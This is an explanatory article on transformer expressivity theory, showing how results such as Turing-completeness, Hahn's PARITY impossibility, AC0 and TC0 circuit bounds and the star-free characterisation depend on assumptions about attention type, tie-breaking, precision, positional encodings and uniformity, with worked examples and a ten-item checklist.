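# How transformer expressivity results depend on assumptions about attention, precision and positional encodings

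## Recording what an expressivity theorem assumes

A transformer is the type of neural network on which almost all large language models run. It converts each token of a text (a word, part of a word or a single character) into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which each token's vector takes in information from the others. Research on expressivity studies which functions such a network can compute, or which sets of strings it can recognise, under some setting of its parameters, whether or not training ever finds that setting. Theorists prove results about simplified mathematical models of a transformer. One reason to simplify, according to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025), is that real attention uses the exponential function, which is awkward to analyse. The full set of assumptions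 a theorem makes about the transformer is its idealisation, and changing the idealisation may change the conclusion.

Two of the best-known theorems in the field seem to contradict each other because they define "transformer" differently. *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) proves that transformers can compute anything a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can compute. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that transformers cannot compute PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. Even a machine with two states can solve PARITY, by switching state at every 1. Neither proof contains a mistake. The model in the first paper can write out as many intermediate tokens as it needs and store numbers with unlimited digits. Hahn's model has to answer as soon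 as it has read the input, and each of its attention heads (the parts that look at other tokens) takes in exactly one position.

The lecture slides *Transformers and Turing Machines* (Chiang, Rawski and colleagues, 2024) first parody the theorem as "Transformers are Turing-complete!!!1", under the heading "too informal". The corrected version specifies a transformer decoder with average hard attention, position embeddings and intermediate steps. Each added phrase is an assumption that anyone applying the theorem to a real model has to check.

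### One layer, computed by hand

The first layer takes one vector per token as input. This vector is a word embedding, which identifies the token, usually added to a positional encoding, which identifies the token's position. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately.

In attention, three linear maps turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The score that position i gives to position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension. A weighting rule turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the output at position i is the resulting weighted average of the values.

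In this example, the input is the three-token string *abc*, and queries, keys and values are single numbers. The keys of *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, 1 and 0, their values are 1, 0 and 1, and the query at the third position is 2. Multiplying the query by each key gives scores of 2, 2 and 0, so *a* and *b* tie for the highest score.

Softmax attention, which real models use, makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the score, so every visible position gets some weight. For example, if *a* scores 2 and the other two visible positions score 2 and 0, the weight on *a* is e²/(e² + e² + e⁰), or about 7.39/15.78. Unique hard attention puts all the weight on a single highest-scoring position, choosing either the leftmost or the rightmost if there is a tie. Average hard attention splits the weight equally among all positions tied for the highest score.

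| Weighting rule | Weight on *a* | Weight on *b* | Weight on *c* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.532 |
| Unique hard, ties to the left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unique hard, ties to the right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average hard | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every row uses the same parameters, but each gives a different output. Multiplying the query by ten makes the scores 20, 20 and 0, and the softmax output becomes roughly 0.5000000005. Softmax therefore approaches average hard attention as the gaps between scores grow, but it does not approach unique hard attention while the top two scores are tied.

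The layer next adds the attention output to the vector that came in (a residual connection) and applies the feed-forward network, which is a linear map, then the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x) in each coordinate, then another linear map. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of worked constructions, show that the feed-forward network can always cancel the residual connection, so the example can ignore it. Suppose the network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − ½, which equals x − ½. If this is the last layer and a positive number means "accept", the softmax model outputs 0.032 and accepts *abc*, the leftmost model also accepts, the rightmost model rejects, and the average hard model outputs exactly zero. Whether zero means "accept" depends on the definition. Yang and colleagues count it as a rejection, while Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *What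 Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, accept at a probability of one half or more, which includes an output of zero.

Real transformers also rescale the vectors between these steps. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean from each entry, divides by the square root of the variance plus a small constant ε, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The layer can magnify arbitrarily small differences to full size only if ε is zero. For example, the vector (δ, −δ) has mean zero and variance δ². With ε = 0, the result is (1, −1) however small δ is. With ε = 0.00001 and δ = 0.000001, the result is about (0.0003, −0.0003), so the difference remains small. According to Strobl and colleagues, the original definition had ε = 0, but every implementation they know of sets it above zero. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, warn that the way layer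 normalisation is modelled can drastically change expressivity, but they omit it from their own definition, as many theorists do.

### Recognising a language at every length

A formal language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. PARITY, for example, is the set of all bit strings with an odd number of ones. To use a transformer as a recogniser, theorists usually take the vector at the last position after the last layer, reduce it to one number with a linear map, and use that number's sign to accept or reject the string. The transformer recognises the language if it accepts every string in the language and rejects all others, at every length. A single error, even on a string of ten million bits, means that it does not recognise the language.

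Expressivity results should cover inputs of every length, even though any real model has a maximum, because the question becomes trivial once length is capped. Yang and colleagues show how to pack any Boolean function of m bits into one feed-forward network with 2^m hidden units, one per possible input. For 20 bits, that is about a million units, each of which checks for one string. Such a lookup table can compute PARITY or any other function of those bits, so it shows nothing about transformers. Without a cap, a fixed set of parameters has to handle more inputs than any table could list. Kolaitis and Sengupta compare this with a finite automaton, which has finitely many states and accepts strings of any length.

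The practical objection still has some force. Strobl and colleagues reply that context windows keep growing and that some predicted failures appear at short lengths, as in one experiment where transformers failed to learn PARITY on strings of 2 to 50 bits. The reply is fair but incomplete, because a typical impossibility theorem, such as Hahn's, holds "for all sufficiently large n", where n is the input length, and gives no usable figure for how large n must be. Finding out whether failures start at length 50 or 50 billion requires an experiment or a much more quantitative proof.

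### Upper and lower bounds

A lower bound is a construction: it exhibits a model of a given kind that solves a problem, or such a model for every problem in a class. Here is a complete one for MAJORITY, the task of deciding whether more than half the bits of a string are ones. Set all queries and keys to zero, so that every score ties, and let each position's value be its bit. Softmax and average hard attention both output the fraction of ones. Subtract one half, and accept if the result is positive. One layer is enough, without any positional encoding. (Under unique hard attention the same parameters simply copy the first or the last bit.)

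This construction proves that suitable parameters exist. It gives no reason to think that training will find them, and it doesn't guarantee that they will work on a real machine. If a string of odd length n has exactly one more 1 than 0s, the final number is 1/(2n), which is about 0.0005 for n = 1,001. The arithmetic must be precise enough to distinguish this number from zero.

An upper bound is a proof that every model of a given kind can solve only problems in some class. If a problem is outside the class, no training data, optimiser or initialisation will produce a model of that kind that is right at all lengths. The theorem does not imply that the model fails on most inputs or on short ones, because a single error at some enormous length would be enough to satisfy it. It also does not imply that the model can solve every problem in the class.

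An impossibility result may not carry over to real transformers if its assumptions make the idealised model weaker than the real one, for example by letting attention see only one position, whereas the concern for a possibility result is assumptions that make the model stronger. Hahn proves an impossibility result for unique hard attention while allowing exact numbers, any positional encoding and any function inside each position. Restricting these cannot make the model more capable, so the result also covers unique hard attention with 16-bit numbers. Pérez and colleagues prove that their model is Turing-complete with exact numbers, which does not establish that it remains so with limited precision, and they show that with fixed precision it is not.

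### The circuit classes AC0, TC0 and NC1

Most upper bounds for transformers place them in a class of Boolean circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates with a fixed number n of input bits, so recognising a language takes a family of circuits, one for each n. A circuit's size is the number of gates, its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and the fan-in of a gate is the number of wires entering it.

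Circuits suit transformers because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and computes each layer at all positions in parallel. A typical proof, as Kolaitis and Sengupta describe it, replaces every part of a layer with a small circuit gadget and connects the gadgets. Because the number of layers is fixed, the resulting circuit has constant depth. The gates the gadgets need depend on how the transformer is idealised, and those gates determine the circuit class.

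AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates of unlimited fan-in. One example is deciding whether a bit string contains two ones in a row. A circuit can do this with an AND gate for each neighbouring pair of bits and one OR gate that takes all the AND outputs, so its depth is two for any string length. AC0 circuits are good at checking whether a pattern occurs somewhere in the input but bad at counting.

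TC0 adds threshold gates, which output one when at least k of their inputs are ones. A single threshold gate computes MAJORITY. PARITY is also in TC0. For each odd k, a circuit can test whether the input has exactly k ones by using two threshold gates to check that it has at least k but not at least k + 1. An OR of these tests over all odd k computes PARITY in constant depth with about n threshold gates. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that AC0 circuits cannot compute PARITY, so TC0 is strictly larger than AC0, and this separation does not depend on any conjecture.

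NC1 circuits can have depth of order log n, but their gates take only two inputs. Given five cups in a row and a list of n rearrangements of them, one problem in NC1 is to decide whether applying the whole list in order returns every cup to its starting place. A circuit can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in the same way until one remains, so 1,024 rearrangements take ten rounds. Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is complete for NC1, meaning that a constant-depth solution to it would yield one for every problem in the class. Hence, if TC0 and NC1 are different, the cup problem lies outside TC0. Almost everyone in the field expects that they are different, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta, writing in August 2026, list as open even whether TC0 equals P, the class of problems a Turing machine solves in polynomial time. The argument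 that certain transformers cannot track the cups because they are in TC0 therefore rests on a conjecture, and anyone who repeats the conclusion should also state that it assumes TC0 and NC1 are different.

In the summary by Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers with unique hard attention stay within AC0 even with unlimited rational precision. Those with average hard or softmax attention stay within AC0 if numbers have a constant number of bits, and within TC0 if numbers have on the order of log n bits. The entries for attention and precision therefore determine whether the bound rules out PARITY, which is in TC0 but not in AC0.

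### Uniformity, or how to solve the halting problem with one gate

The definition of a circuit family does not require the circuit for inputs of length 100 to be related to the circuit for length 101. A circuit family can therefore decide some languages that no algorithm can. If all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, one such language contains the string of n ones exactly when program n eventually halts. No algorithm decides this language, because that would solve the halting problem. In a circuit family, the circuit for length n can be the AND of all the inputs if program n halts, and a constant zero if it runs forever. One of these two circuits is correct for each n, so a correct family exists, and it has constant depth and tiny size. Nobody could build this family, because choosing the correct circuit for every n requires knowing whether program n halts.

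Uniformity prevents this by requiring that one simple procedure produce the circuit for every input length. In L-uniformity, a Turing machine with logarithmic memory must be able to determine, for example, the type of gate 17 and whether its output feeds gate 40. DLOGTIME-uniformity is stricter because it requires the machine to do this in logarithmic time.

A positional encoding can supply a transformer with answers in the same way. If the encoding of position n may be any function of n, then one of its coordinates can be 1 when program n halts and 0 otherwise. A model that reads off that coordinate at the last position decides the halting language without using attention. Yang and colleagues warn that unconstrained dependence on n allows constructions for undecidable languages, and they recommend that the parameters and encodings for all lengths up to N be computable in time polynomial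 in log N. Pérez and colleagues impose a similar condition on their encodings, explicitly to rule out cheating. Strobl and colleagues rank the ways a model may depend on n. They consider parameter values that change with n a stronger dependence than positional encodings that change with n, because training would have to produce a different transformer for each maximum length. They consider a parameter count that grows with n stronger still.

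### The checklist

Strobl and colleagues wrote their survey to explain why so many published results seemed to disagree, and they end its definitions with a list of how the transformers that theorists study differ. The ten entries here follow that list and spell out tie-breaking, rounding, depth and width. A theorem is ready to use once all ten entries have been filled in for it.

1. Attention type: softmax, unique hard or average hard. Go by the formula and ignore the name. Hahn's "hard attention" is unique hard, that of Pérez and colleagues is average hard, and other theorists call the average kind "saturated". In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), "hardmax" again means the average kind.
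2. Tie-breaking. In the *abc* example the leftmost and rightmost rules gave 1 and 0.
3. Precision and the rounding rule. Lin and Barcelo distinguish a constant number of bits, a number of order log n, a number polynomial in n, and no limit. Rounding after every addition can give a different result from rounding once at the end of a sum. Suppose numbers have eight bits after the binary point: the weights 1/n in the MAJORITY construction then round to zero once n passes 512, and the average vanishes with them.
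4. Positional encoding: none, the position i itself, i/n, 1/i, sines and cosines, or anything at all. With no encoding and no mask, a transformer cannot tell *ab* from *ba*.
5. Mask. Without one, every position sees every other. A causal mask hides later positions, and a strict causal mask hides the position itself too. A strict mask on the *abc* example removes *c* from its own view, and the softmax output drops from 0.532 to exactly 0.5.
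6. Layer normalisation: present or absent, before or after each sublayer, ε zero or positive. Some constructions apply it only to selected coordinates of the vector, which the standard architecture does not do.
7. Depth and width as functions of n. Depth is nearly always constant. The length of the vectors often isn't, and some results that capture a whole circuit class need vectors that grow polynomially with the input.
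8. Uniformity. Does one set of parameters serve all lengths, and could a computer produce the encodings?
9. Intermediate output tokens, also known as chain of thought: none, or how many as a function of n. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, softmax decoders with logarithmic precision stay inside TC0 if they write on the order of log n tokens, while average hard attention decoders with the same precision and polynomially many tokens recognise exactly the languages in P.
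10. Acceptance criterion. Under the sign criterion any positive number will do. Under a fixed margin the number must clear some constant that does not shrink with n. The MAJORITY construction passes by sign and fails by margin, since its worst case is 1/(2n).

### Two rows of the survey, filled in

The survey's summary table gives each result one row. The row for Pérez and colleagues says, in effect, that transformers can recognize every recursively enumerable language with positional encodings i, 1/i and 1/i², average hard attention and unbounded steps. (A language is recursively enumerable if some Turing machine accepts exactly its members, possibly running forever on other inputs.) The row for Hahn's hard-attention theorem lists PARITY and the language of balanced brackets as languages transformers cannot recognize with real-number precision and leftmost hard attention. The table is a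 good index, but applying either theorem requires details found in the original papers.

| Entry | Pérez and colleagues: Turing-complete | Hahn: cannot compute PARITY |
|---|---|---|
| Attention type | Average hard; the score is minus the absolute value of the dot product | Unique hard; any scoring function |
| Tie-breaking | Equal shares | First position; other rules, such as a random choice, also work |
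| Precision and rounding | Exact rational numbers, no rounding | Unlimited; the internal states need not even be numbers |
| Positional encoding | i, 1/i and 1/i² | Any function of position |
| Mask | None in the encoder, causal in the decoder | None |
| Layer normalisation | Absent | Allowed, as is any other function applied to one position at a time |
| Depth and width | One encoder layer and three decoder layers; width depends on the Turing machine and not on n | Any fixed number of layers and heads |
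| Uniformity | One set of parameters for all lengths; encodings computable in polynomial time | No requirement |
| Intermediate tokens | Unlimited | None |
| Acceptance | Some output step produces a vector from a designated final set | A label computed from the last position |

The model of Pérez and colleagues is small. It simulates a Turing machine with q states and s symbols using vectors of 2q + 4s + 11 numbers, so a machine with ten states and four symbols needs 47 numbers per token. Under the condition in the acceptance entry, the model cannot explicitly reject a string outside the language; it just never produces a final vector. Strobl and colleagues consider this easy to repair for decidable languages.

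The entries also show why the results on PARITY differ. Unlike Hahn, Pérez and colleagues let attention be shared among tied positions and allow unlimited intermediate tokens. Precision and positional encodings do not explain the difference, because precision is unlimited in both columns and Hahn allows any positional encoding, including the three that Pérez and colleagues use. Unlimited intermediate tokens are enough even without shared ties, since Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a decoder with unique hard attention recognises every recursively enumerable language if it can write an unbounded number of tokens. Hahn's theorem therefore does not apply to a chatbot that reasons at length in text before it answers. It may still apply to a model that must answer at once, and the next entry to check is whether that model's attention picks out one position at a time.

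## Checking the attention assumption: kinds of hard attention

Hard attention comes in several versions, and some quite simple languages are recognisable with one version but not another. In this table, "yes" means that some model of the given kind recognises the language at every length.

| Strings that... | Unique hard, leftmost ties, no encoding | Unique hard, rightmost ties, no encoding | Unique hard, any encoding | Average hard, any encoding |
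|---|---|---|---|---|
| start with *a* and end with *b* | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| read the same backwards | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| consist of balanced brackets | No | No | No | Yes |
| contain more ones than zeros | No | No | No | Yes |

The two columns without positional encodings assume a strict causal mask and an answer computed at an end marker after the string. The columns also differ in their encodings because theorists rarely change only the attention rule. The last two rows isolate the effect of the attention rule, because unique hard attention fails there whatever the encoding, while average hard attention succeeds without one.

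### Making a transformer ignore its input

To prove the PARITY result, Hahn takes any transformer with unique hard attention and fixes a small share of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. The other bits stay free, but the output depends on at most c of them, where c is a constant that does not grow with the string's length. When more than c bits are free, at least one of them has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the transformer's answer, so the transformer is wrong on one of the two strings.

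With one layer this is easy. The output comes from the last position, which holds an end marker, so only the heads at that position matter, and their queries don't depend on the bits. The score such a head gives to position j depends only on j and the bit there, so each position has two possible scores. If we take the position with the highest possible score and fix its bit to the value that achieves it, no other position can outscore it, and the head attends there whatever the other bits are. Eight heads need at most eight fixed bits, so on a million-bit string at least 999,992 bits then have no effect.

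A second layer makes the adversary's task harder because its heads can read the first-layer output at any position. The adversary must then account for the first-layer heads at all n positions, and fixing a separate bit for each would leave no bits free.

Hahn's solution starts by listing, for each head at each position, the k positions that could get the highest scores, where k is a large constant. A head's query depends on the token at its own position, so the head needs one list for each value of that token. If the adversary fixes one position on a list to the value that gives it its highest score, the head can never attend to any position ranked lower, so at most k positions can influence it. Doing this for every list is enough.

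The adversary first fixes the positions that appear on a great many lists. Fixing each such bit deals with many heads at once, so few bits are needed. If k is 1,000, this step fixes at most 0.2% of the string in the first layer. Each remaining head then shares favourite positions with only a bounded number of other heads. Next, the adversary sets a small random share of the remaining bits to random values. This fails to deal with a head only if none of its k favourite positions is set to its best value, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially as k grows.

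With n heads, a typical random draw would still fail for a few of them. Hahn therefore uses the Lovász local lemma, a probability theorem. If each bad event is unlikely enough and depends on only a few of the others, then some outcome avoids them all. So a suitable choice of bits exists, although the proof does not identify it.

Every first-layer vector now depends on a bounded number of input bits. The adversary can treat those vectors as a new input, delete the first layer, and repeat the procedure on the next layer. In a two-layer model, the adversary can fix about 5% of the bits in each round and still leave 90% free.

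The constants in the proof are enormous. If each vector depends on at most c bits before a round, it depends on at most c(2^c·kH + 1) afterwards, where H is the number of heads. Even with c = 1, one head and k = 10, which is far smaller than the proof needs, the bound is 21 after one layer and about 440 million after two. For a two-layer model, the proof therefore guarantees a mistake only on strings of hundreds of millions of bits or more, though real failures may start at much shorter lengths.

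Hahn's method of fixing input symbols works only on languages where a few symbols can't determine the answer. For example, a hard-attention transformer can recognise the strings that contain no zeros by using one head to find a zero and rejecting if there is one. Fixing a single bit to zero already decides the answer, so the method gives no contradiction. It does work on balanced brackets, as it does on PARITY. Hahn makes the first fifth of the string opening brackets and the last fifth closing brackets, then applies the theorem to the rest. The string can still be balanced or unbalanced, but the transformer's output no longer depends on most of the brackets that determine which.

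### From hard attention to AC0 circuits

*Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) proves a stronger result by a simpler argument. Every language that a unique hard attention transformer recognises is in AC0, again with any positional encoding and any function computed at each position.

The proof works because a unique hard attention head copies one vector instead of averaging several. The value at each position can therefore be computed from a record of what that position has copied so far. In Hao and colleagues' version of the model, each position starts with its symbol, its position number and the string length, and at each layer it appends the records its heads selected. Attention scores can be arbitrary real numbers, but only their order matters, so the proof replaces them with their ranks.

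These records are short, and their size is always proportional to log n. For 1,000 symbols from a two-letter alphabet, the starting record takes 22 bits: ten for the position, ten for the length and two for the symbol. With one head per layer, the record doubles to 44 bits after the first layer and 88 after the second. For a million symbols, the record takes 42 bits at the start, 84 after the first layer and 168 after the second.

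Small records make small circuits possible. A circuit can compute any function of b bits by brute force, with one AND gate for each input pattern, which takes roughly 2^b gates. When b is a constant times log n, 2^b is a polynomial in n. The circuit for one head at one position then works as follows:

1. Compute the scores of all positions in parallel, by brute force.
2. Compare every pair of scores.
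3. Use an AND gate for each position to check that it wins or ties all its comparisons.
4. Use a second AND gate to check that no earlier position does so too, which leaves only the leftmost winner.
5. Copy that position's record with a layer of AND gates and a layer of OR gates.

The depths that Hao and colleagues give add up to eleven levels of gates per transformer layer, regardless of the string's length, and nothing in the list requires counting.

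Because the model is in AC0, established results from circuit theory apply to it. It cannot compute PARITY or MAJORITY, which are outside AC0. It also cannot recognize balanced brackets. Adding n opening brackets before a string of n brackets and n closing brackets after it gives a string that is balanced exactly when the original has as many opening as closing brackets, and AC0 circuits cannot check that equality.

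Circuit theory also gives a stronger limit than Hahn's argument on how well unique hard attention transformers can compute PARITY. Hahn's argument guarantees errors on half of the strings that contain the fixed bits, but if the adversary fixes 100 bits, only one string in 2^100 contains them. Johan Håstad's work on circuits in the 1980s implies that on long enough strings, AC0 circuits, and therefore unique hard attention transformers, agree with PARITY barely more than half the time.

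AC0 still includes some languages that no finite automaton can recognise. Hao and colleagues build a two-layer transformer that recognises one of them, the palindromes. In the first layer, each position attends to its mirror image and records whether the two symbols differ. In the second, the last position attends to the leftmost mismatch, if there is one. In *abcca*, the leftmost mismatch is at the second symbol, where *b* is paired with *c*, so the transformer rejects the string. The construction needs positional encodings so that each position can attend to its mirror image.

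### Without encodings: exactly the star-free languages

Without positional encodings, we have an exact characterisation rather than only an upper bound. Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2024) proved in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* that transformers with unique hard attention, strict masking and no positional encoding recognise exactly the star-free languages.

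In a regular expression, the star means "repeat any number of times". A language is star-free if an expression can define it without the star, using only single symbols, the empty string, the empty set, union, concatenation and complement. For example, the language (ab)\*, which contains *ab*, *abab* and so on, can be defined without the star as the set of strings that don't start with *b*, don't end with *a*, and contain neither *aa* nor *bb*. These conditions don't need a star because "any string at all" can be written as the complement of the empty set. The language (aa)\*, the strings of *a*s of even length, is not star-free, and neither is PARITY, because both require counting modulo two.

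The proof uses linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe positions in a sequence. A basic formula such as Q_b is true at a position that holds the symbol *b*. The formula "φ since ψ" is true at a position if ψ was true at some earlier position and φ has been true at every position in between. This logic defines exactly the star-free languages, so translating formulas into transformers and back is enough.

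Take the formula Q_# ∧ (Q_b since Q_#) over the symbols *a*, *b* and #. At the last position of a string, it is true if the string ends in # and only *b*s separate that # from an earlier one. The translation turns "since" into a single act of attention: find the most recent earlier symbol that is not a *b*, and check whether it is #. The settings are:

- The query is 1 everywhere.
- The key is 0 for *b* and 1 for *a* and #, so the score is 1 exactly when the earlier symbol is not a *b*.
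- The value is 1 for # and 0 otherwise.
- Ties go to the rightmost position, and the mask is strict.

The feed-forward network then combines the result with the position's own symbol by computing ReLU(x + y − 1), where x is the attention output and y is 1 if the position holds #. This is 1 only if both are 1. Here is the computation on *a#bb#*:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
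|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | # | b | b | # |
| Key | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attends to | nothing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attention output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Final result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last position gives 1, so the model accepts. If every earlier symbol is a *b*, all scores tie at 0, and the head attends to a *b* and outputs 0, which is also correct. One layer is enough here because the keys and values are linear functions of the symbol. The general construction of Yang and colleagues uses two layers for each "since", and the first only prepares queries, keys and values. Nested formulas become stacks of such layers.

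The proof of the other direction shows that a transformer without encodings can produce only finitely many different vectors, regardless of the input length. A first-layer vector depends only on a position's own symbol and the one symbol it attends to, if any. For a two-letter alphabet, there are at most 8 possible vectors after one layer, 80 after two and 6,560 after three. A formula can describe each case, using "since" to express "the most recent position with the top score". Because there are finitely many vectors, the precision entry in the checklist hardly matters here. The theorem allows exact real numbers, but a fixed number of bits would be enough.

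Such transformers recognize exactly the star-free languages when their depth is unrestricted, but at any fixed depth there are some star-free languages they cannot recognize. For causally masked, rightmost attention, Yang and colleagues give the example of checking whether a string of *a*, *b* and *c* has k + 1 *a*s in a row after every *c* is deleted. The minimum depth for this task is k + 1 layers.

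### Leftmost or rightmost

The construction for *a#bb#* depends on the tie-breaking rule. With leftmost tie-breaking, the last position would attend to the *a* at the start and output 0, so the model would reject a string it should accept. Changing other parameters can't repair this in general. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a causal mask and no positional encodings, models with only leftmost tie-breaking recognise a strictly smaller class of languages than models with rightmost tie-breaking.

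Rightmost attention can simulate leftmost attention in two steps. The first head computes, for each position, whether any earlier position satisfies the matching condition. A second head then attends to the only match with no match before it, which is the leftmost one. Leftmost attention cannot simulate rightmost attention. For example, a rightmost head can read the previous symbol by giving every position the same score, since ties go to the nearest position, but a leftmost head with tied scores always selects the first position in the string.

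The language that separates the two consists of the strings that start with *a* and end with *b*. Alternating strings *ababab...* show why leftmost attention fails to recognize it, assuming the model computes its answer at an end marker. In the first layer, the position a leftmost head selects depends only on which symbols have occurred and the order in which they first appeared. From the third position on, that information is always "*a*, then *b*", so all later *a*s get identical vectors, and so do all later *b*s. By the same reasoning, the second layer's vectors alternate between two values from the fifth position on, and each further layer delays the start of this pattern by two more positions. A three-layer model therefore produces the same result at the end marker for *ababab*, which is in the language, and *abababa*, which is not.

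This example depends on the end marker. If the model instead computes its answer at the last symbol of the string, that position already encodes whether its symbol is *b*, and a leftmost head can fetch the first symbol, so leftmost attention recognises the language. The two classes still differ under that convention, because appending a fixed symbol *c* to every string provides an end marker. Anyone who quotes this example should therefore say where the model computes its answer.

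According to Jerad and colleagues, the weaker class excludes brackets nested to a bounded depth and any language that depends on which symbols are next to each other. It still includes checks on how a string begins, or on whether given symbols occur in a given order with gaps allowed. They suggest that this may explain why other researchers found that trained transformers struggle with the flip-flop task, in which a model has to recall the most recently written symbol. The link is plausible because leftmost attention cannot find the most recent item, and they show that softmax attention with fixed precision and no positional encodings recognises the same class. They did not train any models to test the explanation.

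The tie-breaking rule stops mattering once a model has positional encodings and enough precision, because the model can then break ties itself. Suppose a string has 100 tokens and unequal scores differ by at least 0.5. Subtracting j/1,000 from the score of position j makes the leftmost of any tied positions win, and no score changes by more than 0.1, so unequal scores keep their order. Adding j/1,000 instead makes the rightmost win. The results of Hahn and of Hao and colleagues assume leftmost tie-breaking but allow any positional encoding, so they also hold for rightmost tie-breaking.

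### Average hard attention can count

Hao and colleagues use the same subtraction to show that average hard attention can do everything their standard form of unique hard attention can. The subtraction removes ties, and without ties the two rules are identical. Averaging also adds an ability that unique hard attention lacks.

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) show this in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* with a variant of the one-layer MAJORITY construction given earlier. "Saturated" is their word for average-hard attention. A single head again averages over the whole string, but each 0 now has the value (1, 0) and each 1 has (0, 1). On 1011001, which has three zeros and four ones, the output is (3/7, 4/7). The second number is larger, so the model accepts. Changing the last bit to 0 makes the output (4/7, 3/7), so the model rejects.

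The difference between the two numbers is 1/7 here, and it is tiny for a close vote on a long string. Merrill and colleagues pass the pair (difference, 0) through layer normalisation. With ε = 0, this turns both (1/7, 0) and (1/1,000,001, 0) into (1, −1). The gap is then the same size at every odd length, so the recogniser also passes a fixed-margin acceptance test. With ε above zero, as in real implementations, the recogniser fails this test.

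They also trained one-layer transformers on MAJORITY, using strings that averaged about 50 bits, and tested them on strings that averaged up to 250. The models learned the task and generalised to longer strings, doing so best without any positional encoding. This is direct evidence against treating unique hard attention as a model of what trained transformers can do, since no transformer with unique hard attention can compute MAJORITY at all lengths.

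Besides recognizing MAJORITY, average hard attention can simulate a temporal logic with counting, in which formulas can compare how often things have happened. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof of this by Barceló and others.

Jerad and colleagues point out, however, that with fixed precision and no positional encodings, rightmost unique hard attention recognises strictly more languages than average hard attention. Averaging loses its advantage when there are too few bits to store a count, and it still cannot single out the most recent match.

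### Why averaging stays within TC0

The AC0 proof does not work for average hard attention because an average may depend on any subset of the positions. The number of possible vectors therefore grows exponentially, and a short record of copied items can no longer describe them. Merrill and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the size of the numbers.

Their numbers are floats, defined as fractions whose denominator is a power of two. They also assume that each function inside the transformer lengthens its input by at most a constant factor. A sum of n floats can use the largest of their denominators, and its numerator gains about log n bits, so summing 1,000 floats adds roughly ten bits. Every number in the network therefore has on the order of log n bits, as in the AC0 proof.

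The circuit also starts in much the same way, computing the scores by brute force and finding the maximum by pairwise comparison. Then, instead of copying one record, it sets the values at all positions below the maximum to zero, adds up the rest, and divides by the number of positions that reach the maximum. This addition moves the bound from AC0 to TC0, because threshold gates can add n short numbers in constant depth, while AND, OR and NOT gates cannot.

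Whether average hard attention is in TC0 depends on how floats are defined. If the model may use any fraction, a single number can store the entire string, because adding fractions can multiply their denominators. For example, let a 1 at position i contribute 1 divided by the i-th prime number. The string 101 then gives 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10, and since 10 = 2 × 5, the denominator shows that the ones are at positions one and three. Merrill and colleagues prove that such a model can recognise every language if the only restriction on its final function is the length of its output.

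Their circuits are also non-uniform, so the bound alone does not exclude undecidable languages. *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) shows that the circuits are L-uniform for models whose numbers have on the order of log n bits and whose scoring functions need only modest memory to compute. Uniform TC0 lies inside P, so every language such a transformer recognises can be decided in polynomial time.

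### Does training produce average hard attention?

Transformers are usually trained with softmax attention, so the case for average hard attention depends on whether softmax ends up close to it. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) argued that it does, because training makes the weights grow. They documented this growth in several language models, including Google's T5, and proved that a network approaches its saturated form as its parameters grow.

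According to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021), an overview of this line of work, the magnitude of T5's parameters grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. Training for sixteen times as many steps would make the parameters four times as large. If all parameters grow by the same factor and a layer's inputs stay the same size, its queries and keys also become four times as large, so its attention scores become sixteen times as large. Before this growth, a position that scores 0.5 higher than another gets 1.6 times as much attention weight. Afterwards, it scores 8 higher and gets about 3,000 times as much.

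The measurements partly agree. The same overview compares the vectors inside transformers with those of their saturated versions. The similarity is zero for randomly initialised models and high, but below 1, for large pretrained ones. Smaller language models reached a saturation level of 1.00 early in training. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues also found that some heads focus on a few nearby positions while others average over the whole input. The averaging heads are evidence that average hard attention is a better description than unique hard attention.

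However, growth preserves a tie only if the scores are exactly equal. A difference of 0.01 becomes 0.16 after the growth described above, and with enough further growth one position takes nearly all the attention weight. A head that now averages over almost-tied positions could therefore end up picking a single one. The argument can also fail if a model normalises its queries and keys before multiplying them, because larger query and key matrices then do not by themselves produce larger scores.

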